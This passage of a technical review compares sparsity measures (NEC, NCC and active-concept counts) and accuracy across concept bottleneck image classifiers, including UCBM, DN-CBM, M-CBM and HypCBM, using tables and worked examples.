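NEC depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image, whichever concepts are active. In the earlier example with six concepts and three classes, the dense model has an NEC of 6, and adding a gate that leaves two concepts active doesn't change that. Sparse weights reduce NEC to 2 while all six concepts remain active. Sparse activations therefore don't improve a model's rank by NEC, however short they make the explanation of an image.

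This makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. Du and colleagues list the coarse-to-fine model with an NEC of about 29, but Panousis and colleagues designed it with gates on the activations and a dense final layer. Du and colleagues must have changed the final layer or counted something other than its weights, and they don't explain which. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the name ANEC for accuracy with a strict budget of K active concepts, which limits activations rather than weights, so ANEC figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

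NEC also restricts the model's vocabulary, for example to at most 1,000 concepts for the 200 bird species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* objects to this cap and proposes NCC, which counts the contributions behind each decision instead of the weights.

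## Sparsity at both levels: Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models

A CBM can have both sparse weights and sparse activations. The Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Model (UCBM) of Schrodi and colleagues does this by putting a concept selector before a penalised final layer. On ImageNet, it uses about 42 concepts per image, while models with only sparse weights use thousands, and it is slightly more accurate. However, its accuracy advantage comes from using a different source of concepts. The difference in concept count also shrinks or even reverses when the explanation only has to cover why the model chose one class over another.

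### Attributes in groups

An earlier model already combined the two kinds of sparsity. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, predicted how beautiful people find photographs of the British landscape, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their network first estimates the probability that each of 102 attributes, such as "climbing" or "swimming", is present. It then combines the attributes into as many as 150 groups. The activation of group i is

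$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}}$$

where a_j is the probability of attribute j, and the weights G_ij of each group are never negative and add up to 1. The formula works like a soft "and". If a group gives two attributes a weight of 0.5 each and their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the group's activation is 0.6. If the second probability is only 0.01, the activation falls to 0.09. A group that requires many attributes is therefore almost never active, and training drives most of the weights in G to zero.

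The final layer multiplies each group's activation by a weight and keeps only the K largest contributions, so different photographs can use different groups. Marcos and colleagues trained the model with nine values of K at once, so a user can choose K after training.

With five groups per photograph, the model ranks about 80 per cent of photograph pairs correctly by beauty, compared with 82 per cent for an ordinary network (reported as Kendall's τ of 0.609 and 0.645). The supplement to *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* shows that accuracy levels off beyond five groups. Only 27 attributes and nine groups matter much to the score, so the whole model fits in one diagram.

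This model has a single output. With a thousand classes, the K largest contributions to each class score could come from different concepts, and the total number of concepts used could again be large. Schrodi and colleagues avoid this by selecting concepts before the final layer, so every class score depends on the same few concepts.

### Concepts from the network's own features

UCBM doesn't start from a list of phrases. It uses CRAFT, a method that looks for recurring patterns in the features of a trained network. CRAFT collects the features of many images in a matrix A and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

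$$A \approx UC$$

Each row of C is a concept, represented as a direction in feature space, and U gives the amount of each concept in an image. The concepts have no names, so a person learns what one means by looking at the image crops that activate it most, which might all show striped fur.

To check these concepts, Schrodi and colleagues erased the blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, and the similarity between the image and the saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. They also judged that 12 of 100 random ImageNet concepts mixed unrelated things. GPT-4o wrote names for the concepts that were often good but sometimes wrong, such as "ocean textures" for crops that look more like a starry sky, so the researchers corrected them by hand.

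The model computes a concept's activation as the cosine similarity between the image's features and the concept's direction, then normalises it. These similarities are almost never zero, so the model needs a selector to make them sparse.

### Three selectors and one objective

Each selector has a learned, nonnegative offset o_j for every concept. The offsets account for the fact that activations may spread over a wider range for some concepts than for others. In the table, c_j is the activation of concept j. The example has activations of 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, with offsets of 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1.

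| Selector | Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Subtract the offset and set negative results to zero | 1.5, 0.7, 0, 0.2 |
| JumpReLU | Keep c_j unchanged if it exceeds the offset, otherwise set it to zero | 2.0, 1.2, 0, 0.3 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | Subtract the offset, keep the k largest results and set the rest to zero | 1.5, 0.7, 0, 0 |

All three pass only positive values, so a concept that is weaker than average in an image can't appear as a "not X" reason. A concept that is present can still count against a class through a negative weight.

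The model learns the weights W, the biases b and the offsets o together by minimising

$$\sum_{i} L\big(W\pi(c_i)+b,\ y_i\big) + \lambda_w R(W) + \lambda_\pi S(\pi)$$

where π is the selector, L is the prediction error and R is the elastic net. S is a penalty on the selector's output. For ReLU, S is another elastic net, which shrinks the activations as well as removing some. For JumpReLU, S is the number of active concepts itself. That count has no slope, so training uses an artificial one for activations close to the offset. TopK needs no penalty because k sets the limit directly.

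In early experiments the models relied too much on a single concept. Schrodi and colleagues therefore added concept dropout, which randomly switches off 10 or 20 per cent of the selected concepts during training, so the model has to base its decision on more of them.

With TopK, k alone controls how many concepts are active for an image, while λ_w controls how many each class uses and the dropout rate controls how widely the decision is spread across concepts. With the other two selectors, all the settings affect the number of active concepts.

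It is less clear how sparse the weights are. Schrodi and colleagues train with Adam, a standard algorithm that doesn't normally leave weights at exactly zero, and they don't report an NEC for UCBM.

### Active concepts and accuracy

Schrodi and colleagues count a concept as active for an image if its activation is non-zero after selection and its weight is non-zero for at least one class, which need not be the predicted one. To compare models, they average the number of active concepts over images.

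They retrained the earlier models on the same backbones as UCBM and limited VLG-CBM to an NEC of 5. The figures in brackets are the total number of concepts in each model.

| Model | ImageNet, active | ImageNet, accuracy | CUB, active | CUB, accuracy | Places365, active | Places365, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 4,238 (4,521) | 78.09% | 212 (212) | 74.38% | 1,820 (2,008) | 50.67% |
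| VLG-CBM | 3,019 (4,300) | 78.78% | 662 (671) | 75.44% | 1,383 (2,186) | 51.67% |
| UCBM, no selector | 3,000 (3,000) | 79.80% | 200 (200) | 75.15% | 1,825 (1,825) | 52.41% |
| UCBM, ReLU | 48 (3,000) | 79.07% | 61 (200) | 74.61% | 162 (1,825) | 50.86% |
| UCBM, JumpReLU | 43 (3,000) | 79.49% | 62 (200) | 74.57% | 166 (1,825) | 51.24% |
| UCBM, TopK | 42 (3,000) | 79.32% | 64 (200) | 74.96% | 162 (1,825) | 51.20% |
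| Ordinary network | n/a | 80.9% | n/a | 76.7% | n/a | 53.69% |

These counts come from the journal version. The preprint, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, gives the ReLU model 51 active concepts on Places365 instead of 162. Accuracy and penalty strengths are the same in both versions, so the researchers may have changed how they count active concepts.

The rows for UCBM with and without a selector isolate the effect of sparse activations, since the backbone, concepts, dropout and weight penalty are the same. TopK lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet, 0.2 on CUB and 1.2 on Places365. These losses are small given that it removes 98.6 per cent of the concepts on ImageNet, 68 per cent on CUB and 91 per cent on Places365.

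The selector therefore can't be why UCBM beats the label-free model. Without a selector, UCBM leads by 1.7 points on ImageNet, 0.8 on CUB and 1.7 on Places365, and TopK reduces this lead. The lead probably comes mostly from the concepts. CRAFT chooses them to reconstruct the network's features, so they preserve much of what the network uses to classify, while a list of phrases from a language model may not. The training procedures also differ.

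VLG-CBM is about half a point more accurate than UCBM with TopK on both CUB and Places365. Part of this gap may come from leakage through VLG-CBM's class-dependent labels, a problem that *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* also reports. UCBM can give up some sparsity for accuracy by keeping more concepts. Schrodi and colleagues varied the number of active concepts and found settings that beat VLG-CBM on Places365 with fewer active concepts, but none that matched its accuracy on CUB.

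### From five weights to 3,019 concepts

VLG-CBM has an NEC of 5 but uses 3,019 of its 4,300 concepts, because different classes use different concepts. With five non-zero weights for each of 1,000 classes, the model has 5,000 in total, so each concept in use is linked to fewer than two classes on average. If the five concepts for each class were chosen at random, about 2,960 would be in use. The classes therefore share concepts no more than chance would predict, even though many classes are similar breeds of dog.

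These concepts' activations are almost never exactly zero, so nearly all 3,019 concepts count as active for every image. For example, a photograph of a truck has some activation for a concept that only the goldfish class uses, and this slightly changes the score for "goldfish".

A stronger penalty on the weights could set whole columns of W to zero, which would remove those concepts from every class. But the model would have a smaller vocabulary, and Schrodi and colleagues found that accuracy falls when UCBM has fewer concepts. With a selector, the model can keep 3,000 concepts and still use only 42 for a given image.

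### Why this class and not the runner-up

The count of active concepts includes everything that could change any class's probability. A reader often has a narrower question, such as why the model chose class k over class m. The difference between their scores is

$$s_k - s_m = \sum_j (W_{kj} - W_{mj})\,c_j + b_k - b_m$$

A concept affects this difference only if it has a non-zero weight in one of these two rows of W. At an NEC of 5, two rows have about ten non-zero weights, so the reader needs at most about ten concepts to explain the difference, rather than 3,019. An NEC is an average, so some pairs of classes will require more. The label-free model has about 30 weights per class, which puts its limit at about 60 concepts. The limit for UCBM with TopK is 42, but the reader will probably need fewer because many active concepts may have little weight for either class. By this count, VLG-CBM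 has the lowest upper limit of the three.

The other 3,000 or so concepts still affect the probability of the predicted class through softmax, but most affect it very little. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 90 per cent and an unlikely class has 0.01 per cent. If a concept raises the score of the unlikely class by 1, the probability of the predicted class drops only to 89.98 per cent. Many such changes could add up, so the larger count still matters, but it greatly overstates how many concepts a person has to read to understand a typical decision.

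Schrodi and colleagues also counted how many concepts cover 95 per cent of the contributions to the predicted class, ignoring their signs.

| | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBM, no selector | 8.8 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| UCBM, ReLU | 3.8 | 4.7 | 15.7 |
| UCBM, JumpReLU | 5.1 | 4.5 | 25.1 |
| UCBM, TopK | 5.0 | 5.3 | 24.7 |

On ImageNet, TopK reduces the number of active concepts 71-fold, but the number needed to cover the predicted class's score falls only from about nine to five, and on CUB that number hardly changes. The penalty on the weights already keeps the explanation of a single class fairly short on these two datasets. The selector makes a bigger difference on Places365.

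UCBM with TopK misclassified a photograph of a tench, giving "eel" a score of 7.71 and "tench" 7.05. The five largest contributions to "eel" add up to 7.11, and those to "tench" add up to 6.94. Two concepts are on both lists, so eight concepts account for most of both scores. But these contributions explain only 0.17 of the 0.66 difference between the scores. The rest comes from smaller contributions and the biases. Because at most 42 concepts are active, a reader could still go through all of them.

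Schrodi and colleagues gave these figures to GPT-4o and asked for a weight change that would correct the prediction. It proposed raising the weight of the strongest tench concept by 0.125, which is the lead of 0.66 divided by that concept's contribution of 5.27. It should have divided by the concept's activation, which was about 15.5 (the contribution divided by the weight of 0.34). An increase of slightly more than 0.043 would have been enough. Because some proposed edits were too strong, the researchers used the training images to scale them down. They halved this one, and the smaller increase corrected the prediction. None of the three edits they report changed overall accuracy by more than 0.006 points.

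The number of concepts needed also varies between classes. Typically a single concept covers 95 per cent of the score for "goldfish" or "piggy bank", while classes such as "Golden Retriever" need about 13. A one-concept explanation is short, but the concept may simply represent the class itself. The label-free model filters out class names from its concepts, but UCBM can't do this because its concepts have no names.

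TopK sets the same limit for every image, however easy the image is to recognise. *AnyBottle* (2026) also discovers its concepts without labels, but it first reduces them to a small set for the task and then lets the number used vary by image.

### The Bernoulli mask on other concepts

Schrodi and colleagues also tried replacing their own selectors with the gates of the Concept Discovery Model, which open at random with a learned probability. The gates closed far less often than in the original experiments.

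| | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained share in the original, CLIP ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 21.3% | 8.3% |
| Retained share in the original, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.0% | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| Retained share in UCBM | 66.5% | 100% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy in UCBM | 77.42% | 74.93% | 50.91% |

Unlike the model in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, UCBM uses features from an ordinary classifier, concepts from CRAFT and a penalised final layer.

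The length of training may matter more. Panousis and colleagues trained for up to 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and Places365 and up to 2,000 on CUB, with a learning rate for the gates ten times that of the final layer. Schrodi and colleagues trained UCBM for 20 passes. UCBM's gates may not have had time to close if they started about half open, as they would with small initial weights. The results fit this explanation, because every gate stayed open on CUB, which has by far the fewest training images, while some closed on the other two datasets.

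The strength of the penalty could also explain the difference. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), which uses the same gates to tell generated images from real ones, describes β as controlling the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues list penalty strengths for their own selectors but not α or β for the mask, and their public code gives training commands only for TopK.

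The share of active concepts could also depend on how they were counted. If the count used the smooth mask values from training, every concept would be active because none of those values is exactly zero. That would fit the result on CUB, but it would fit the lower shares on the other two datasets only if very small values were rounded to zero.

So the retained shares of 66.5 per cent and 7 to 9 per cent can't be traced to one cause. The comparison shows that the settings from one experiment may not carry over to other concepts, but not that a tuned mask would do worse than TopK. With TopK, a user who wants 42 concepts just sets k to 42.

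The mask also lowers accuracy on all three datasets here, though it usually raised it in the original experiments. This supports the idea that the original gains came from restoring information that the CLIP concept scores had lost. UCBM's concepts already preserve most of the network's features, so the gates have less to restore.

### Random concepts behind a selector

With a dense final layer, enough random concepts can reproduce any linear classifier on the backbone's features, so Schrodi and colleagues tested whether TopK prevents this by replacing the discovered concepts with random ones and varying k. On all three datasets, accuracy with random concepts fell quickly as k got smaller, while accuracy with discovered concepts stayed high over a much wider range of k. They conclude that TopK effectively controls information leakage.

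The test shows that a short list of discovered concepts is more useful than a short list of random ones, but not that the discovered concepts carry only the information a person would see in their image crops. There are about 10⁹⁵ ways to choose 42 concepts out of 3,000, so the choice alone could easily identify one of a thousand classes. CRAFT also finds its concepts in a network trained on the same classes, so some of the concepts may stand for a class rather than something simpler.

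UCBM's selectors have less room for leakage than the gates of a Concept Discovery Model, which can open even when the concept's own score is low. UCBM learns only one offset per concept. With ReLU and JumpReLU, a concept is active only if its own score is high enough. With TopK, it must also rank among the top k concepts.

### What ten people preferred

Schrodi and colleagues asked ten people to compare explanations from UCBM with TopK and from the label-free model, both trained on ImageNet. The participants were unpaid volunteers with a strong background in machine learning, but none worked on concept-based models or had seen UCBM's explanations before. For each of 20 images, they rated the two models' explanations on a scale from one being clearly more comprehensible to the other being clearly more comprehensible. Both models had classified 80 per cent of the images correctly and the rest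 wrongly.

For each model, participants saw the five concepts with the largest contributions, each with a name and example images. UCBM's concepts come only with images, so the researchers named them. For the label-free model, whose concepts come only with names, the researchers retrieved images using SigLIP, a model that matches images to text.

Participants preferred UCBM in about 65 to 70 per cent of comparisons and the label-free model in about 15 per cent. Results were similar for correct and incorrect predictions. When asked for their reasons, participants chose relevance to the prediction in 66.5 per cent of comparisons, relevance to the image in 55 per cent, and informativeness in 55 per cent.

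The preference is clear, but it may have little to do with sparsity. Both explanations had five concepts, and the researchers had removed the sizes of the contributions, so participants couldn't see how much of the decision those concepts covered. They did see different concepts, with different names and images, in the two explanations. People named the UCBM concepts after looking at the crops, while an automatic search supplied the images for the label-free model, which may have put the label-free model at a disadvantage.

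The researchers checked how many of the five concepts were visible in each of the eleven photographs they use as examples. In total, 49 of 55 were visible for UCBM, 14 for the label-free model and 16 for VLG-CBM. The label-free model's explanation of a graduation cap included "graduated cylinder", and VLG-CBM's concepts for a photograph of a broom included "mexican food". Eleven photographs chosen and judged by the researchers are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. UCBM's concepts also come from image features, while the other two models start from phrases that a language model associates with each class, so concept source could explain this difference too. Running the same check on UCBM without its selector would show how much of the improvement comes from sparse activations.

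## Counting contributions to each decision: Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Models

NEC, the number of non-zero weights per class, is the same for every image, and a count of active concepts includes many that barely affect the prediction. A concept's contribution, its weight multiplied by its activation, depends on both the class and the image. Researchers can therefore measure an explanation's length by counting how many of the largest contributions make up most of a class score. This works for a model whether its weights or its activations are sparse, but the result depends on the cut-off, how negative contributions are treated and which classes are averaged.

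### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used such a count for its model, DN-CBM. The model gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a list of features into a longer list of activations and then rebuilds the features from those activations. An L1 penalty keeps most of the activations at zero for any one input, which encourages each unit to respond to a single recognisable thing.

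They trained the autoencoder on CLIP's features for a large set of unlabeled web images. With CLIP's ResNet-50, it has 8,192 units, eight times the number of features. They name each unit after the word, among the 20,000 most common in English, whose CLIP text vector is closest to the vector the unit adds to the rebuilt features. They use the same named units for every dataset and retrain only the final layer.

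DN-CBM's final layer can also have an L1 penalty, so the model can be sparse in both its concept activations and its predictor weights. With ViT-B/16 it scored 79.5 per cent on ImageNet and 55.1 on Places365, against 80.2 and 55.1 for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. Rao and colleagues chose these models for accuracy alone, from settings that included no penalty on the weights.

To measure the length of explanations in models with different penalties, they counted how many concepts an image needs on average to reach 90 per cent of the class score. More accurate models needed more concepts on all four datasets. Rao and colleagues report that very few concepts per decision are enough if a small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

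They also tested whether people can repair a short class rule. They trained a DN-CBM on photographs in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, and kept five concepts per class. The land bird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and the meaningless "clic". When they deleted the concepts that did not refer to birds from both classes, accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71.3 to 86.6 per cent.

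The units' names can be unreliable. For a photograph of a crosswalk, Rao and colleagues list "street" (+1.26), "intersection" (+0.75), "chinatown" (+0.70) and "sunlight" (+0.48) as the largest contributions, and the last two are odd reasons. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025) only partly reproduced the results and found that many active units did not match their names. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) addresses similar problems by removing units that people can't interpret or use to steer the output, then adding concepts the user wants.

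An autoencoder doesn't guarantee a short list of concepts either. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) trains one for each dataset but describes every image with at least 650 concepts. It tunes this number by how well the concepts reconstruct the image's features.

### Naming the concepts and learning them again

DN-CBM works only with CLIP, because it names concepts using CLIP's text vectors. De Santis, Tong and colleagues removed this restriction in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Their Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM) starts from any image classifier already trained on the task.

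De Santis and colleagues first train a sparse autoencoder on that classifier's features. For ImageNet, the autoencoder has 8,192 units, of which about 39 are active per image, and the reconstructed features preserve 96.7 per cent of the classifier's accuracy. The researchers then discard units that are never or rarely active, since these hardly affect accuracy.

Next, GPT-4.1 names each remaining unit. It receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, half of which are chosen to look similar to the first ten. It is told not to use class names. Merging near-identical names leaves 278 concepts for CUB, 2,648 for ImageNet and 73 for ISIC2018, a dataset of skin lesions in seven classes.

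De Santis and colleagues next have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, and train a new linear concept layer on these labels. They do this because a unit's name is only a guess at what the unit responds to, so the autoencoder's activations, which DN-CBM uses as concept scores, may not match the name. The new layer's scores instead reflect what GPT-4.1 recognises as the named concept. On CUB, GPT-4.1's labels agreed with the human ones 69.5 per cent of the time when it received 25 images in a grid and 74.0 per cent when it received one at a time, though the human labels are noisy. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

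Finally, M-CBM standardises the concept scores and fits a sparse final layer with GLM-SAGA, as in the label-free model. The new concept layer almost never outputs exactly zero, so M-CBM has sparse weights but dense activations, even though its concepts come from the autoencoder's sparse activations.

### The number of contributing concepts

To compare models, De Santis and colleagues define the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For image i, class k and concept j, let

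$$u_{kj}^{(i)} = \left| W_{kj}\, c_j^{(i)} \right|$$

be the size of the contribution, whatever its sign. Sort these sizes from largest to smallest and write the s-th largest as u with the subscript k(s). The number of concepts needed to cover a share τ of the total is

$$n_k^{(i)}(\tau) = \min\left\{ n : \sum_{s=1}^{n} u_{k(s)}^{(i)} \ \ge\ \tau \sum_{j} u_{kj}^{(i)} \right\}$$

and NCC is its average over all N images and all C classes:

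$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C} n_k^{(i)}(\tau)$$

Suppose the contributions to one class have sizes 3.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The running totals are 3.0, 4.0, 4.5, 4.8 and 5.0. Covering 95 per cent of the total means reaching 4.75, which takes four concepts. Covering 90 per cent means reaching 4.5, which takes three, and covering everything takes all five.

At full coverage, NCC equals NEC if no concept score is ever exactly zero. Every non-zero contribution is counted, and under this condition a contribution is non-zero exactly when its weight is. The count for a class is therefore its number of non-zero weights, whatever the image, and the average over classes is NEC.

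NEC and NCC differ when activations are sparse. In the earlier model with six concepts and three classes, the version with a gate that leaves two concepts active before a dense layer has an NEC of 6 but an NCC of 2 at full coverage. The version with sparse weights and no gate also has an NCC of 2. Zeros in either the activations or the weights can therefore lower NCC, but these two different kinds of explanation count as equally short.

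### Accuracy at five concepts

VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes that list it. When De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the accuracy of the ordinary network at an NCC of only 1.5, so its labels leak the class almost completely. They therefore compared M-CBM with a version of VLG-CBM that looks for every concept in every image. Running this version on ImageNet would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor, so that result is missing.

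The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5 with 95 per cent coverage, and also at an NEC of 5 for M-CBM. Balanced accuracy is the mean accuracy across the seven lesion classes, which differ greatly in size.

| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ISIC2018, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, NCC 5 | 58.08% | 61.44% | 64.29% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM with CLIP ResNet-50, NCC 5 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 39.85% | 46.71% |
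| DN-CBM with CLIP ViT-B/16, NCC 5 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 42.47% | 60.23% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image, NCC 5 | 69.12% | 64.55% | 64.63% | n/a |
| M-CBM, NCC 5 | 73.70% | 72.75% | 70.14% | 72.18% |
| M-CBM, NEC 5 | 72.54% | 69.38% | 68.97% | 71.23% |
| Ordinary network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 75.37% | 76.15% |

M-CBM, the label-free model and VLG-CBM use the same backbone on each dataset, and all three have sparse weights. M-CBM's lead therefore comes from its concepts and their labels. This lead depends heavily on the labeller. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and the model that merged concept names with open-source models, M-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell to 56.8 per cent on ImageNet, below the label-free model. Accuracy fell much less on CUB, to 71.4 per cent.

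DN-CBM is at a disadvantage because its CLIP backbone was not trained on these tasks. Rao and colleagues also note that their autoencoder didn't find fine details such as the body parts of birds. Still, its 60.2 per cent on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 is 19 points below the accuracy Rao and colleagues report without a limit on concepts. This gap is hard to reconcile with their claim that short explanations reduce accuracy only slightly, although the two groups count contributions differently and may have trained the final layer differently.

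De Santis and colleagues report accuracy at NEC 5 only for M-CBM. On CUB and ImageNet, it is well above the accuracy that Srivastava and colleagues reported for the label-free model in separate experiments, and two to three points below that of the original VLG-CBM. But given the test with random phrases, we can infer little about VLG-CBM's concepts from its accuracy.

M-CBM also has some leakage. On CUB, it was more accurate with its real concepts than with random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate with either from 10 upwards. Even at a low NCC, its accuracy with random phrases was far above chance.

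### What the extra concepts are for

NEC limits a model's vocabulary most when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues point out that images of the same class can look very different. ImageNet's pineapple images, for example, include peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. Such a class may need many concepts, though only a few matter for any one image. Under NCC, a concept with a nonzero weight for the class adds little to the count if its contribution is small in most images.

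| Concepts | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to M-CBM | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| In use at NCC 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
| In use at NEC 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Most that an NEC of 5 allows | 1,000 | 35 | 5,000 |

The argument fits ISIC2018, where an NEC of 5 allows only 35 concepts and the model with an NCC of 5 uses 47. Accuracy there is 3.4 points higher under NCC, the largest gain of the three datasets. On CUB and ImageNet, the NEC limit allows far more concepts than are available, so it can't explain the gain of about one point.

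A simpler reason, which applies to all three datasets, is that an NCC of 5 is a looser limit than an NEC of 5. A model with an NEC of 5 always has an NCC of 5 or less, since a class can't need more concepts than it has non-zero weights. Limiting NCC instead lets the model use additional weights whose contributions mostly fall into the uncounted 5 per cent. De Santis and colleagues show images for some of the extra concepts, and these concepts look meaningful. Comparing the two models on unusual photographs of a class would show whether the extra concepts serve their intended purpose.

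### What the count leaves out

The omitted 5 per cent of contributions can decide a close prediction. Suppose the contributions to each of two classes have a total size of 10. The omitted ones can then shift each class's score by up to 0.5, and the difference between the scores by up to 1.0. If the counted contributions put one class ahead by 0.8, the omitted ones could put the other ahead by 0.2. Some images also need many more than five concepts, which the average doesn't show.

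In one ImageNet example, M-CBM classified a photograph as "bridegroom" mainly because of five concepts, including "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", that together contributed 9.48. The other 2,643 concepts added a net 0.26. Like any "others" bar, this total may include larger positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

NCC avoids cancellation by ignoring signs, but the concepts it counts can then add up to only a small part of the score. Take contributions of +3.0, −2.9, +0.2 and +0.1, which give a score of 0.4. Their sizes add up to 6.2, and the first two cover just over 95 per cent of that, so the count is 2. Those two add up to only 0.1, a quarter of the score. A count based on the score itself can do worse. The first concept already exceeds 90 per cent of 0.4, so such a count could stop at one and leave out the strongest evidence against the class. Rao and colleagues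 don't explain how their count handles negative contributions.

The count also depends on how a model represents an absent concept. In the earlier golf-course formula, a photograph with only grass and sky has two contributions, 2.61 and 1.85, and both are needed to reach 95 per cent coverage. If the model subtracts the average "building" activation from each photograph's, the missing building contributes 0.78 and the count rises to three, although the class score stays the same.

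NCC counts the contributing concepts for each class separately, then averages the counts with equal weight for the predicted class and its rivals. On ImageNet, 999 of the 1,000 classes in the average are rivals. If the predicted class needed 50 concepts and every other class needed five, NCC would be 5.045. In the six-concept model with zeros at both levels, the explanation of the predicted class contains two concepts and the two rival classes have no contributions, so NCC is 0.67.

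De Santis and colleagues mention a version of NCC that covers only the predicted class. The charts in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* also rank contributions to that class alone. Counting only these contributions is closer to what a reader sees, but it leaves out the evidence for the runner-up class.

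## Accuracy when activation sparsity is matched or removed: hyperbolic and multimodal models

NEC and NCC measure how long an explanation is, but not whether the zeros change accuracy. Testing that requires varying the sparsity of the activations while keeping everything else the same. Schrodi and colleagues did this with their TopK selector, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Similar tests of two newer image models and a text model suggest that a model trained with sparser activations loses little accuracy, while cutting a dense model down to a handful of concepts can reduce accuracy much more.

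### Concepts as cones

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* presents HypCBM, a model whose activations are sparse without any penalty on them. It uses HyCoCLIP, a relative of CLIP that places images and phrases in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits trees of categories, because the number of branches in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth. General phrases such as "cat" lie nearer the centre, specific ones such as "Persian cat" lie farther out, and images farther still.

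Each concept has an entailment cone that opens outwards from it, and examples of the concept should lie inside the cone. The activation of concept j is

$$a_j = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi_j}{\omega_j}\right), \qquad \omega_j = \arcsin\frac{0.253}{r_j}$$

where φ_j is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image, ω_j is half the cone's width, and r_j is the length of the concept's vector. The model drops very general concepts, those with a length below 0.27. At that length ω_j is about 70 degrees, and at twice that length it is 28 degrees, so specific concepts have narrower cones.

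The threshold η is 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the dataset. If ω_j is 40 degrees and η is 1.4, an image 20 degrees off the axis gets an activation of 0.9, one 50 degrees off gets 0.15, and one 60 degrees off gets exactly zero. The image at 50 degrees is outside the cone but still gets a positive activation, so the rule is looser than the paper's phrase "geometric entailment" suggests.

For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated true pairs such as "Persian cat" and "cat" from random pairs of words. This worked poorly on CUB and on SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, so for those two they compared several thresholds on validation images, which meant tuning the amount of activation sparsity for performance.

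### Cutting a dense model to match

HypCBM's final layer has an elastic net penalty, so its weights are sparse too. The paper describes its budget K as the number of active concepts, but it reaches each budget by changing the penalty on the weights. K is therefore better read as a weight budget, like NEC.

HypCBM beats a label-free baseline at every budget from 5 to 100. To test whether sparse activations explain this, the researchers kept only the baseline's highest activations for each image, matching the number active in HypCBM. The table also includes the baseline with all its activations, run on HypCBM's backbone. CLIP-20M and HyCoCLIP-20M were trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs.

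| Model and backbone | K = 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100 (613 concepts)** | | | | | |
| Label-free, CLIP-20M | 39.7% | 48.9% | 55.4% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Label-free cut to match, CLIP-20M | 25.0% | 39.1% | 55.1% | 61.3% | 63.1% |
| Label-free, HyCoCLIP-20M | 25.6% | 34.6% | 56.3% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| HypCBM, HyCoCLIP-20M | 44.3% | 54.4% | 60.9% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| **SUN397 (1,935 concepts)** | | | | | |
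| Label-free, CLIP-20M | 45.8% | 53.4% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Label-free cut to match, CLIP-20M | 42.3% | 50.2% | 58.4% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Label-free, HyCoCLIP-20M | 34.3% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 59.1% | 61.5% |
| HypCBM, HyCoCLIP-20M | 49.3% | 58.3% | 65.7% | 69.9% | 71.3% |

The researchers conclude that sparsity "consistently" hurts the baseline, so HypCBM's lead must come from the meaning of its activations. Limiting the baseline to 5 concepts does lower its accuracy, by 14.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on SUN397. But at budgets of 50 and 100, accuracy changes by between −1.4 and +0.7 points, and it rises in three of the four cases. On SUN397, keeping 50 of 1,935 concepts (2.6 per cent) does not lower accuracy.

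Part of the accuracy loss at low budgets may come from limiting weights and activations at the same time. On CIFAR-100, five weights for each of 100 classes give 500 weights in total, fewer than one per concept. If these are spread evenly across concepts, an image with five active concepts has only about four non-zero products across all classes, and most classes are scored by their bias alone. With 50 weights per class and 50 active concepts, the image has about 400 products. But by the same calculation, SUN397 has only about five products at the lowest budget, and its accuracy loss there is much smaller, so this can't be the whole explanation.

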